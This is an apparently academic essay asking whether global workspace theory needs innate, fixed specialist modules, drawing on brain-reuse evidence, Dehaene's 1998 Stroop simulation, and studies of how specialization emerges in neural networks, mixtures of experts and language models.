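Some of the apparent sharing may come from the coarseness of the scans, as with the word area. Even the small regions in Anderson's count each covered about 1.5 square centimetres of cortex. Jungé and Dennett suggest that a region might contain many neurons that could each have served any of several functions, but that development and learning assign each neuron to only one. The region would then be active in many tasks although no neuron in it was shared. They add that activity in many tasks is evidence that a region has multiple uses, but doesn't show that it kept an original function while gaining new ones.

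Averaging brain images across people can also make a language area look less selective than it is in each individual, because its exact position differs from one person to the next. An image from Evelina Fedorenko's work at MIT, released through Newswise, illustrates this effect. Dividing a region more finely can also reveal that it contains both shared and selective tissue. *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* (2026) divides the insula, a fold of cortex hidden deep in the side of the brain, into some zones that serve several domains and others that are selective for one.

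Klein raises a different doubt, that an active region may contribute nothing to the task. The fMRI signal seems to reflect the input a region receives more closely than the output it sends. Hearing the word "kick" might therefore activate motor areas only because activity spreads to them, without helping anyone understand the word. He recommends a test based on the fact that neurons respond less when they have just been active. If one task weakens a region's response to another, the same neurons are probably doing the same work in both. An experiment on bilingual people found this effect across their two languages in the left anterior temporal lobe. This is good evidence of sharing, though only between two very similar uses.

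If Jungé and Dennett are right, specialists may have dedicated hardware on a scale too fine for scanners to detect. But this would not save the whole fixed-architecture criterion, because they propose that the neurons acquire their functions partly through learning.

### Whether they can run at the same time

Anderson thinks that if several activities share a circuit, they can usually use it at different times, because an animal seldom has to cope with, say, a storm, a predator and a potential mate at the same moment. When it does, one of them is usually more urgent. He accepts that people's activities will interfere with each other when they need the same circuit at once, and he regards this interference as evidence for his theory.

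One of Anderson's examples is remembering a telephone number by silently repeating it, which seems to use some of the circuits for speaking and hearing. People remember less if they have to talk or hear irrelevant speech at the same time. In another experiment, Glenberg and Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People were slower when the movement went against the action in the sentence, as when they had to pull their hand back to answer that "close the drawer" made sense.

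Interference alone doesn't prove that two specialists share a circuit, since workspace theory also predicts it when two tasks compete for the workspace. The details of the interference can help to tell these explanations apart. For example, people have more trouble remembering words that sound alike, as one would expect if they were storing the words in a system for speech. A general shortage of workspace capacity would not explain why the sound of the words matters.

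If specialists share many brain regions, they may have to take turns rather than work in parallel, which would make the first workspace condition somewhat harder to meet. But that condition requires only that several specialists can run together, not that every pair can. Someone walking down a street can keep her balance, recognize a friend and follow what he is saying at the same time, so any circuits these activities share don't prevent them from running together.

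It is less clear how the brain coordinates several uses of one circuit. A computer program can copy a component for each task that needs it, but the brain has to reuse the same circuit. Anderson admits that his theory lacks a model of this coordination. Klein expects that such a brain would have to put a lot of effort into suppressing responses that are wrong for the situation.

### Zerilli's smaller modules

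The philosopher John Zerilli accepts much of the evidence for reuse and asks what kind of module is compatible with it. His best candidate is the cortical column, a narrow cluster of neurons running through the layers of the cortex, which the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle described in the 1950s. A column would do a very small job, such as helping to detect an edge or judge depth, and many larger activities could use it. Zerilli rejects large modules dedicated to vision or language and also questions whether the small ones are innate.

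Even a column may not specialize in a single job if the network around it strongly affects what it does. Zerilli regards this as the main difficulty for his proposal. He also grants that some highly practised skills seem to run autonomously and to be partly encapsulated, but he thinks we can explain this without supposing that each skill has its own module.

Columns are much too small to be the specialists of workspace theory, since recognizing faces or analysing syntax would take many of them. If Zerilli is right, a specialist is a larger assembly of reusable parts, and a child who learns to read might acquire one largely by connecting columns she already has.

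## Whether workspace theory needs innate or fixed specialists

The leading workspace theorists accept that people can acquire specialists by learning. Baars thought of many specialists as highly practised skills. Baars and Franklin (2003) say the theory makes "minimal assumptions", the first of which is that one can view the brain as a collection of distributed specialized networks. A network that a child develops while learning to read fits this description as well as one she was born with.

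Dehaene and Naccache (2001) are more explicit. They cite Fodor for the claim that unconscious processing depends on modules, but the only psychological features of modules they mention are encapsulation, domain specificity and automatic processing. They decline to discuss whether each module has its own neural circuit. They think a complex process can run unconsciously if it has suitable pathways, which may be "established by evolution, laid down during development, or automatized by learning". This is why the difficulty of a computation is a poor guide to whether it needs consciousness. Recognizing a face, reading a word and keeping one's balance take a great deal of computation, but people do them effortlessly. Subtracting 8 from 21 takes very little computation but requires conscious effort, because most people have no automatic pathway for it.

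Experiments with masked images support this equal treatment of innate and learned pathways. An experimenter flashes a word or a face very briefly, then covers it with another image so that viewers don't consciously see it. A masked word can still trigger processing that runs from its shape to its meaning and on to the motor cortex, and a masked fearful face can still affect emotional responses. Reading is learned, whereas the response to fearful faces probably owes more to evolution, but both specialists can work without the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache note that many demonstrations of unconscious processing involve skills, such as reading, that took years of training.

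The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that workspace theory can settle whether machines are conscious, but he interprets its specialists in the same way. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls them modules "without committing to any strict interpretation of that term", and two of his three examples, understanding speech in a familiar language and typing, depend on learning. In a note to an earlier draft, *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, he writes that "Full Fodorian (1983) modularity is not required".

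### How a task becomes routine in the 1998 simulation

The simulation of the Stroop task by Dehaene and colleagues shows how learning can transfer a task from the workspace to the specialists. The network's search for a workspace pattern that lets it name the ink and ignore the word is only one stage in a longer sequence:

1. *Naming a colour with no word present.* One colour unit comes on and activates the right naming unit through a direct connection. Some workspace units may be active if vigilance starts high, but they aren't needed, and vigilance soon falls.
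2. *Reading a word in ink of another colour.* The stronger word pathway wins, again without the workspace.
3. *Searching.* After trial 20 of a 200-trial run, the modellers introduce the conflicting task without warning. Each error moves vigilance halfway towards its maximum of 1, while each correct response lowers it by a tenth. If vigilance is 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6, and it takes about ten correct responses to bring it back down. An error also temporarily halves the strength of connections between workspace units that were active together. The failed pattern therefore tends to break up, and another takes its place.
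4. *Performing with effort.* The successful pattern stays active between trials, and even on trials where the word and the ink agree. If it lapses, the network makes an error, and the workspace immediately becomes active again.
5. *Performing by routine.* The connections between the specialists gradually change. The network names the ink correctly for longer and longer periods without the workspace, which eventually falls silent.

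The last stage depends on a rule that adjusts the connections after every response:

change in strength = ε × *R* × sender's activity × (2 × receiver's activity − 1)

Here ε is a constant that sets the speed of learning, and *R* is +1 after a correct response and −1 after an error. Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink and the network correctly answers "red". If the unit for red ink and the naming unit for "red" both have an activity of 0.9, the connection between them grows by ε × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72ε. The workspace is damping the word pathway, so the unit for the word "green" might have an activity of 0.3 and the naming unit for "green" an activity of 0.1. Their connection changes by ε × 0.3 × (−0.8), or −0.24ε. An error changes both connections in the same directions as a correct response, because *R* and the final term (here 0.8 or −0.8) both change sign. Over many trials, the colour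 pathway becomes strong enough to produce the correct answer without help from the workspace.

After practice, a pathway can do alone what once required the workspace, so this specialist's ability is partly learned. But the modellers built in the pathway and learning only adjusted its strength, so the simulation doesn't show that learning can create a pathway where none existed. The simulation is also unrealistic because the network gets better at naming ink colours partly by weakening its connections for reading words, whereas people who practise the Stroop task can still read perfectly well afterwards.

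### Why a specialist's origin makes no difference

Workspace theorists could have been careless in accepting learned specialists, so it matters whether the theory itself gives them a reason to. There is a short argument that it does:

1. Workspace theory explains why information is accessible by how the parts of a system exchange it at the time.
2. If two processors do the same work and have the same connections, they contribute equally to this exchange, even if one is innate and the other learned.
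3. The theory therefore gives no reason to count one as a specialist and exclude the other.

The second step is hard to deny. A key opens a lock because of its shape, whether a locksmith filed it by hand or a machine cut it. Origin can still affect how well a specialist works, and perhaps only evolution can produce a good one for some kinds of work. Even then, a learned processor would fail to qualify only because it did the work badly.

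The argument fits Dehaene and Naccache's view of which information can become conscious. They hold that groups of neurons must represent the information by firing, and that those neurons must have connections both to and from the workspace. Both conditions concern the brain as it is now. The brainstem systems that control blood pressure may fail the second condition, which would explain why people cannot become aware of their workings through introspection. Those systems are presumably innate and about as fixed as anything in the brain, so being innate is also not enough to make a processor one of the workspace's specialists.

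Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a machine that instantly assembles an exact physical copy of you out of lifeless materials. The copy's brain is organized like yours but has never been trained, and they take the copy to be conscious. They were arguing against VanRullen and Kanai, who had proposed that a workspace must be trained to translate between its modules. The example counts equally against requiring specialists to be innate. The copy can recognize faces and read, but it didn't acquire the first ability through biological development or the second through schooling. If the copy has a workspace, specialists don't need either kind of history.

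How convincing this is depends on the kind of consciousness in question. The copy would say and do what you would in the same circumstances, so it's hard to see how it could lack access consciousness. Whether it would feel anything is a matter of intuition, and someone who thinks experience requires a past can disagree. Cleeremans thinks the brain learns to be conscious, but this doesn't necessarily mean that experience requires a past. According to Schwitzgebel, the learning involves building models of the hidden mental states of agents like ourselves. The copy would have the same models without having built them. If the models are what matter, learning is only how humans come to have them.

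Defining a specialist as a processor that does one kind of *work* might make its history relevant again. Many philosophers of biology hold that a part's function depends on why the part exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is its function. Barrett and Kurzban understand the functions of mental modules in this way. On such a view, the copy's face region has no function, because it wasn't selected for anything. Similar reasoning suggests that its activity doesn't represent faces, which matters because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions require modules to generate representations.

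Even if this is right, it doesn't favour innate specialists over learned ones, because learning is also a process of selection. In the 1998 simulation, workspace patterns vary partly at random, errors break up the patterns that fail, and reward preserves those that succeed. Dehaene and Naccache call such simulations "neuronal Darwinism". A child's reading circuits also have their present form partly because earlier versions helped her read. Learned specialists therefore have a history that could give them functions, and the objection applies only to the instant copy.

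Workspace theory probably doesn't need such a strong notion of function. An engineer can find out what a part of an unfamiliar machine does by checking what goes into it, what comes out and what stops working without it. History helps explain how a damaged part can still be *for* something it no longer does. But a face region that has stopped processing faces can't send the workspace information about them, whatever it evolved to do.

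### What has to stay the same

The argument about origin leaves open whether specialists must be stable. They may need to be, because broadcast is useful only if the receivers can interpret it. Dehaene and Naccache describe the workspace as a common "communication protocol". They also think it makes a specialist's information available in its original format, with no need for a second version elsewhere in the brain. The other specialists must then be able to use that format. Suppose the colour specialist's patterns of activity for red and green swapped overnight. The speech specialist would then produce the word "green" for a red light, and memory would store the wrong colour.

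Let *E*(*x*) be the pattern that the sender uses for a fact *x*, and let *D* be the receiver's way of interpreting patterns. Communication succeeds if *D*(*E*(*x*)) = *x*, at least approximately and for the facts that matter. Changing *E* alone will usually prevent this, but *E* and *D* can change together. This condition doesn't depend on where the sender is. A radio station can move to another town without its listeners noticing if it keeps its frequency and language, but most of them would notice at once if it switched to Finnish, even if it stayed in the same building.

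The 1998 simulation is a modest example of different units doing the same job. In runs with different starting connections, the network always reached a workspace pattern that amplified the ink and suppressed the word, but the exact makeup of the pattern varied. Because these were separate runs, they don't show that a pattern can move to new units while a network is using it.

Specialists may not even need to share a code. In VanRullen and Kanai's scheme, each module represents things in its own way, and the workspace translates between them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject some details of that scheme, but they too think a pattern in a module probably causes a different pattern with the same content in the workspace.

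This arrangement makes it easier for specialists to change, so it is well suited to specialists that are still learning. If ten specialists communicated directly in pairs, they would need 90 one-way translations, and a specialist that changed its code would disrupt 18 of them. If they communicated through a workspace, they would need only 20, one into the workspace and one out of it for each specialist, and the same change would disrupt two.

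A specialist must still not change too fast for broadcast to work, so its code has to last at least as long as a single broadcast. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, put the sudden spread of activity that accompanies conscious access at about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. Memories require much more stability, because a code that changed every week would make last month's memories hard to read.

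Over longer periods, the limit on how fast a specialist's code can drift depends on how quickly the receivers adapt, so it differs between systems. For example, if the code drifts by one percentage point a day and the receivers correct a fifth of the accumulated mismatch each day, the mismatch will level off at 5 per cent, where the daily correction equals the daily drift. If they correct only a fiftieth of it each day, it will level off at 50 per cent, and they will misinterpret much of what they receive.

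Many changes do not alter a specialist's code. In the simulation, practice strengthened the colour pathway, but the unit for red ink still stood for red ink. The set of specialists that work together can also change very quickly. Dehaene and Naccache cite an experiment in which people applied an instruction to masked images even though the instruction changed on every trial. They think a conscious instruction can rapidly arrange existing specialists into a new chain, which then runs unconsciously. This would hardly be possible if each specialist also had to learn a new code every time.

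### Whether the set of specialists must vary

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Juliani and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a workspace must be able to interact with a dynamic set of modules. They wrote that the brain's anatomy is largely fixed but that what counts as a module is "dynamically determined based on population activity across multiple brain regions". This is close to Anderson's idea of temporary coalitions. Dehaene also uses the word "coalition" in his lecture slides, where only one coalition of processors sends its outputs to the workspace at a time. If Juliani and colleagues are right, a brain with a completely unchanging set of specialists would not have a workspace, which is almost the reverse of the fixed-architecture criterion.

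Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply with another thought experiment. They imagine a conscious system whose workspace connects to different modules at different times. The system is then given permanent connections to all of them, but some of the connections are inactive at any given moment. They find it hard to believe that the system would lose consciousness when the last connection was added. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a module with an inactive connection is effectively disconnected. The set of modules that can exchange information with the workspace still varies, so the altered system may still meet the condition.

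Their second case, in a footnote, is stronger. Suppose the system can no longer gain or lose modules after some moment. This might limit the range of its experiences, but they see no reason it would stop being conscious. Everyday experience gives this view some support. A person who stares at a blank wall for a few seconds may rely on the same specialists throughout, and she stays conscious.

The dispute doesn't matter much for fixed architecture, because neither side requires the set of specialists to stay the same. Juliani and colleagues require that the set be able to change, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini only allow it to change.

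### What might still have to be innate

The best reason to think fixed structure matters is that it may isolate specialists from one another. If every specialist could consult every other directly, there would be little need for a workspace. Fodor linked this kind of isolation to fixed wiring, but learning could weaken it, because practice strengthens direct routes between specialists. In the 1998 simulation, the workspace becomes inactive once the direct route is good enough. A system that learned a direct route for every task might no longer need a workspace.

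That could happen only if the system never encountered anything new. Dehaene and Naccache think people need consciousness to combine mental operations in novel ways, and nobody can practise every combination in advance. Twenty specialists can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Physical limits also help keep specialists apart, since a brain has no room for a thick bundle of fibres between every two regions. These limits may well be innate, but they restrict which connections can form without determining what each specialist does, so they can keep learned specialists apart too.

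Learning also needs something to start from. The simulated network could find the right workspace pattern only because its initial connections, which were partly random, already included some suitable ones. The modellers also supplied the reward signal. An animal that learns by reward must have some way of telling success from failure before it has learned anything, and pain and the taste of food presumably provide this from birth. This is a good reason to expect innate evaluation in any animal with learned specialists, but it concerns how the animal acquired them. The instant copy could have the same specialists without ever having needed a reward.

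The workspace itself may be more innate than the specialists. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the brain's physical constraints favoured the evolution of dedicated workspace cells with long axons. They consider such details important for neuroscience but "largely irrelevant" to whether a machine can achieve conscious processing.

Consciousness may instead require specialists of particular kinds. Dehaene and Naccache argued in 2001 that at least five kinds must take part in the human workspace, including evaluation circuits, which give things a positive or negative value. In another of the 2026 commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues explain why workspace theorists might have missed further requirements. Researchers developed the theory mainly to explain how conscious states in humans differ from unconscious ones, so they could easily overlook a requirement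 that both meet, just as someone comparing lit matches with unlit ones might overlook oxygen.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues mention specialists for emotion, for choosing actions and for interoception (sensing the body's internal state). They cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks experience depends on a feeling of selfhood that comes from perceiving and predicting the state of one's own body. They also cite Klein and Barron, who think experience arises when a common framework combines information about the body, the environment and the organism's goals. The human specialists for hunger, pain and breathlessness are probably much more innate than the one for reading. If experience depends on these bodily specialists, a system with specialists only for words and pictures might have access consciousness without feeling anything.

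This seems the most plausible way for innateness to matter, but the connection is indirect. The requirement would be for a specialist that does a certain job, and a learned one that did it would qualify. In their commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues also consider the possibility that experience requires living cells. That would be a requirement about materials, which a learned specialist can meet. A child's word area is made of living cells, although reading is learned. They present all of these as possibilities and remain very uncertain whether language models have phenomenal consciousness. None of the possibilities suggests that a system must feel hunger to report what is written on a page.

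### Very small workspaces and the theory's scope

A system may need very little to satisfy the theory's conditions. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, discusses a suggestion by Doerig and colleagues that two neurons connected to a small workspace would be enough, if activity can circulate within it. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about the kind of self-driving car that Dehaene, Lau and Kouider imagined in 2017, which would need several input and output modules, a memory store and a central hub. Many people doubt that such a car would be conscious, and workspace theorists generally deny that the tiny network would be. One response to these doubts is to add a further condition.

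Albantakis thinks it is unscientific to add a minimum size, a complexity threshold or a biological substrate just to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, if the new condition explains nothing. A requirement that specialists be innate and fixed would face the same objection, and it wouldn't solve the problem. An engineer could wire the two neurons permanently and give each a single job. Each would then have dedicated hardware, a definite location and a stable function. They would lack only a biological origin, and an animal could in principle be born with the same circuit.

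Albantakis favours integrated information theory, a rival to workspace theory. On this theory, consciousness depends on the causal structure of a system's parts, so two systems that behave identically can differ in consciousness. This is a much stricter requirement on hardware than any in workspace theory. But it too concerns how the parts affect one another now, so even a theory with strict requirements on physical structure can do without innateness.

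It's harder to know how far workspace theory extends beyond humans. Schwitzgebel argues that we can't establish the theory as a universal truth by analysing the concept of consciousness, since we can conceive of experiences outside a workspace. The experimental evidence comes from humans and other vertebrates, and he doubts that it can support conclusions about very different systems. The same doubt applies to learned specialists. Every human in these experiments presumably had both largely innate specialists and learned ones, so even excellent evidence for the theory in humans would not prove that a system with only learned specialists could be conscious.

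Albantakis adopts a distinction, which she credits to Birch, between a cautious and an ambitious interpretation of the theory. On the cautious interpretation, a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, but the theory has no implications for systems that differ from us, so a critic can't use it to argue that a machine needs innate specialists. On the ambitious interpretation, competition between specialized modules for access to a workspace, together with global broadcast, is evidence of consciousness in any system. Learned specialists can compete for a workspace and receive its broadcasts, as they do when someone reads a sentence and thinks about what it means.

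## How gradient descent produces specialization

Designers fix the layout of an artificial network before training begins: how many layers it has, how many units each layer contains, which units can send signals to which, and what function each unit applies to its total input. Training then sets the weights. A company that releases a language model usually freezes them, so conversations with users don't change them, but engineers can later fine-tune the model by resuming training on new examples.

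A network's layout is the closest thing it has to an innate endowment. In most networks, the layout doesn't determine which units will handle grammar and which will handle arithmetic, so any specialists in those subjects aren't innate. Whether they have dedicated hardware remains open, because gradient descent doesn't reserve a unit for one task, but a unit can still end up with only one.

Whether a specialist has a definite location depends on whether "location" means a unit or a layer. Units in the same layer of an ordinary network are interchangeable, because swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Which unit takes on a job therefore depends on the random starting weights and can't be known in advance. Layers are not interchangeable, since each works on the output of the one before, so a specialist may well appear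 in the same layer in every training run.

How stable a network's specialists are depends on the stage of training. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, they are more stable than any circuit in a brain. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared successive copies of models from three families, saved during training. They ranked each copy's neurons by contribution to the output, then correlated each ranking with the next. The median correlations were between 0.84 and 0.94 during pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, and above 0.99 during post-training, which shapes the finished model's behaviour. Part of this difference may come from how much training separates one copy from the next, but post-training seems to leave most of the division of labour unchanged.

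### Competition between experts

In a mixture of experts, engineers build the separate networks, and training determines what each one does. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced a version in which training divides a task among several small networks, called experts. Another network, the gate, takes each input and assigns every expert a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

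Whether the experts divide the work depends on how the engineers define the error. Let *d* be the correct output, *o* an expert's output and *p* its share. Some earlier systems blended the outputs and measured the error of the blend:

*E* = [*d* − sum of (*p* × *o*)]²

With this error, each expert has to make up for whatever the others get wrong. When one expert changes, the right correction for all the others changes too, and many experts end up working on every input. Jacobs and colleagues wanted competition instead, so they compared each expert with the correct output separately:

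*E* = −log [sum of *p* × exp(−(*d* − *o*)² ÷ 2*v*)]

The variance *v* sets how quickly an expert's credit falls as its error grows. Jacobs and colleagues fixed it at 1, while Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used the same formula with a variance they could choose. An expert's responsibility for an input is its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Gradient descent pushes the expert's output in proportion to its responsibility times (*d* − *o*).

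Suppose there are two inputs, A with a correct output of +1 and B with a correct output of −1. For both inputs, expert 1 outputs +0.1 and expert 2 outputs −0.1. The gate gives them equal shares, and the variance is 0.1.

1. On A, expert 1 misses by 0.9 and expert 2 by 1.1. The squares are 0.81 and 1.21, and dividing them by 2*v* gives 4.05 and 6.05.
2. The exponentials of −4.05 and −6.05 are about 0.0174 and 0.0024. The equal shares cancel out, so expert 1's responsibility for A is 0.0174 ÷ 0.0198, or 0.88.
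3. B is the mirror image, so expert 1's responsibility for it is 0.12.
4. The push on expert 1 is 0.88 × 0.9 = +0.79 from A and 0.12 × (−1.1) = −0.13 from B. The net push is about +0.66, and for expert 2 it is −0.66.

Expert 1 therefore moves towards the right answer for A and expert 2 towards the right answer for B. Meanwhile the gate learns to raise expert 1's share for A from 0.5 towards 0.88, which strengthens the division further. Other definitions of the error have quite different effects on the same two experts (again leaving out constant factors):

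| What training reduces | Net push on expert 1 | Net push on expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the experts' averaged output | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the experts' separate errors | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Competitive error with variance 0.1 | +0.66 | −0.66 |

The averaged output is 0, which is equally wrong for A and B, so the gradients from the two inputs cancel for each expert. Jacobs and colleagues also considered a simpler form of competition, which averages the experts' separate errors. At first it makes these experts more alike, because each gets a larger gradient from the input on which its error is larger. It can still work once the gate begins to give one expert more weight than the other, but they found that the logarithmic version performed better.

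Whether competition drives the experts apart also depends on the variance, *v*. If they start at +*e* and −*e*, the net push on expert 1 is tanh(*e* ÷ *v*) − *e*, which for small *e* is roughly *e* × (1 ÷ *v* − 1). The experts therefore move apart only if *v* is below 1. The push is zero when *e* is zero, so two identical experts would stay identical. They need some initial difference to specialize, but it can be tiny and arbitrary. Swapping their starting outputs would swap their final roles.

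Jacobs and colleagues tested their method on recordings of 75 people saying four vowels. The vowels formed two pairs that are easy to confuse, roughly those of "heed" and "hid" and those of "hod" and "had". At first all the experts moved towards the same compromise. Then small differences in the errors they received sent some towards one pair and some towards the other. A mixture of four experts needed 1,124 passes through the training data on average, compared with 2,209 for a single network of similar size. Both classified 90 per cent of the test recordings correctly. In every run, only two or three of the experts stayed in use.

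Designers can influence how experts divide a task without specifying the division. Nowlan and Hinton trained mixtures of experts on ten vowels and varied the gate's input. When the gate received only the sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position, and a single expert always handled the four front vowels. When it received the speaker's identity instead, the experts divided up the speakers. In one typical mixture, one expert handled 84 per cent of the men and another handled 87 per cent of the children, although the network received no labels identifying speakers as men, women or children.

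Many current language models contain mixtures of experts, in which a gate sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of the experts in a layer. Researchers disagree about what these experts specialize in. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that an expert's share of the tokens from a given source, such as computer code on GitHub, was mostly close to its share of all tokens. Earlier work reviewed in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) suggests that the gate's choices match human-defined subject areas only weakly. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts do specialize, but more often in narrow operations than in whole subjects.

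Zhou and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They identified the neurons that contributed most to each of several kinds of text, such as mathematics, medicine and code. The neurons identified from two samples of the same kind overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples of different kinds. The neurons for one kind were spread over several experts, most of which also contained neurons for other kinds. Specialization evidently does not always follow the divisions between experts that designers set. One reason may be that these models add together the outputs of the selected experts, which is closer to the older blending method than to the competitive method of 1991.

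### Specialization without built-in compartments

An undivided network may also specialize, because tasks can interfere with each other. Suppose two tasks depend on the same weight. Raising the weight increases the first task's error at a rate of 0.3 and reduces the second's at a rate of 0.2. The slope of the total error is 0.1, so gradient descent lowers the weight a little. The first task improves less than it would alone, and the second gets worse. If each task had its own weight, both would improve. Consistent with this, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another over time, become more modular when they learn several tasks than when they learn one.

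But interference between tasks often isn't enough to produce specialization. A network can mix two tasks in its early layers and separate them again later, and gradient descent doesn't discourage this if the answers are right. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks to remember two independent settings, each either on or off. The published version of the study, *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, reports that ordinary training produced units that responded to both. The two halves of the network specialized only when the researchers added a penalty for shared information, meaning how much the activity of one half revealed about the activity of the other. The halves came to behave differently before their connections became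 noticeably separate.

Noise can have a similar effect. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on just one input. Between them were three layers of 32 units, and every unit could influence every unit in the next layer. Training without noise, or with noise of constant size, produced a tangle of connections that solved the task. When the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in many real neurons, the network developed four separate channels.

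Suppose two units both carry an irrelevant signal, one adding 3 to an output and the other subtracting 3. Without noise, they cancel exactly. If the noise is proportional, typically changing each contribution by 10 per cent, they leave an error of about 0.4, which training can remove by keeping the irrelevant signal out. Training cannot reduce noise of constant size this way, because a unit is just as noisy when it carries nothing. Too much noise of either kind harms performance, and even proportional noise failed to produce channels in a network whose units only added up their inputs.

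Qian and colleagues also found that the data needed to discover the channels grew exponentially with their number. If each added channel multiplied the requirement by ten, a network that needed 10,000 examples for four channels would need a million for six. They point out that brains often become modular early in development, guided by evolved processes. Their result suggests why evolution might supply some of the structure even where learning could discover it in principle.

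A third influence is sparsity, or having few active connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to apply five rules to a pair of binary inputs: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). In some runs they added a penalty proportional to the size of the weights. They measured how much each weight contributed to each rule and scored each layer for specialization. A layer scored higher when its important weights each served mainly one rule. Without the penalty, the median score for the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 after 5,000 passes through the data. With a strong penalty, it rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes to 0.88 after 5,000. The first hidden layer stayed much less specialized, presumably because all five rules can use the same early processing.

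A penalty on the squares of the weights worked less well. Its pull on a weight of 0.01 is a hundredth of its pull on a weight of 1, so small weights tend to linger. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights pulls equally hard on both and can remove a useless connection altogether. But sparsity doesn't always produce modules. In a simpler network, Qian and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty left few connections but didn't sort them into channels. Shi and colleagues had also chosen the five rules themselves and given each its own outputs, which may have made the division easier to learn.

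Engineers can also make groups of units compete inside a single layer. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into equal groups and, for each image, switched off all but the most active group. Without correction, such a system tends to collapse, because a group that happens to respond a little more strongly gets more images, learns more from them and then responds more strongly still. They prevented this by adding a term to the error that favored even use of the groups. Another term favored a clear winner for each image. Neither term used information about what the images showed, but classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy on 100 classes of image stayed within about one percentage point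 of an ordinary network's.

Whether individual units specialize can depend even on the function each unit applies to its input. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compared two tasks that have little in common, in recurrent networks that had learned many tasks. When the units' outputs could not fall below zero, 74 per cent of the units specialized in one of the two tasks. When outputs could range from −1 to +1, individual units looked unspecialized, but the networks evidently still had functional specialization, because the two tasks used separate patterns of activity. For example, one task might depend on the sum of two units' activities and the other on the difference between them. Both units then take part in both tasks, but the sum can change while the difference stays the same.

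### How much separation the wiring must provide

Fodor expected restricted wiring to keep processors separate. Béna and Goodman tested how well separate wiring predicts separate function. In their experiments, each of two subnetworks received one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each subnetwork could do its part by recognizing its own digit and sending the other only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

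In the version of the experiment that Béna and Goodman (2021) described in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, each subnetwork had 100 units, so 10,000 connections were possible in each direction. They varied the proportion *p* that existed. The measure of modularity that network scientists commonly use is then

*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *p*)

The modularity measure *Q* can be at most 0.5 for two equal groups. With a tenth of the possible connections between the subnetworks, *Q* is 0.41, which most researchers would consider very modular. Yet by two of Béna and Goodman's three measures, the subnetworks hardly specialized at that level, and specialization began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 100 connections in each direction. The third measure, based on which weights mattered for recognizing each digit, began to rise substantially when *Q* was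 about 0.4.

A likely explanation is that even 100 connections can carry far more than one bit, and the error doesn't penalize the network for using them. This weakens the inference from wiring to encapsulation, because although a missing connection keeps information out, a few connections can let a lot in.

In a later study with smaller subnetworks, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) looked for other conditions that encourage specialization. It helped if the two digits were independent, since a subnetwork can guess the other digit from its own if they usually match. It also helped to give each subnetwork only its own digit. When both subnetworks saw both digits, they specialized only if they had so few units that neither could recognize both. Scarcity of units therefore seems to matter, as well as scarcity of connections. Workspace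 theory puts a bottleneck between specialists, and these results suggest that a very narrow one could help keep them specialized, though the networks were tiny and had no workspace.

Béna and Goodman also measured specialization from moment to moment in trained networks. When the subnetworks could exchange a lot of information, their specialization collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. If only one digit had appeared, the subnetwork that had not yet received its digit began to represent the other's. The weights stayed the same throughout, so what each part of a network does can depend on the input and on what the other parts have sent it, even after training ends.

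### The first steps of training a language model

The experiments described so far mostly used small networks and tasks that researchers had divided in advance. Other researchers have found partly separate sets of neurons for different kinds of reasoning in finished models. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a language model with 410 million weights twice and examined it after every update to see how specialization begins. They tracked 14 tasks involving language, theory of mind and physical reasoning.

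For each task they used pairs of prompts that differed in one place, which changed the correct next word. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct word, then selected the top 983, or 1 per cent of the total. The two tasks that came to share the most neurons both involved matching words like "this" and "these" to a noun. One used regular nouns, such as "books", and the other used irregular ones, such as "children".

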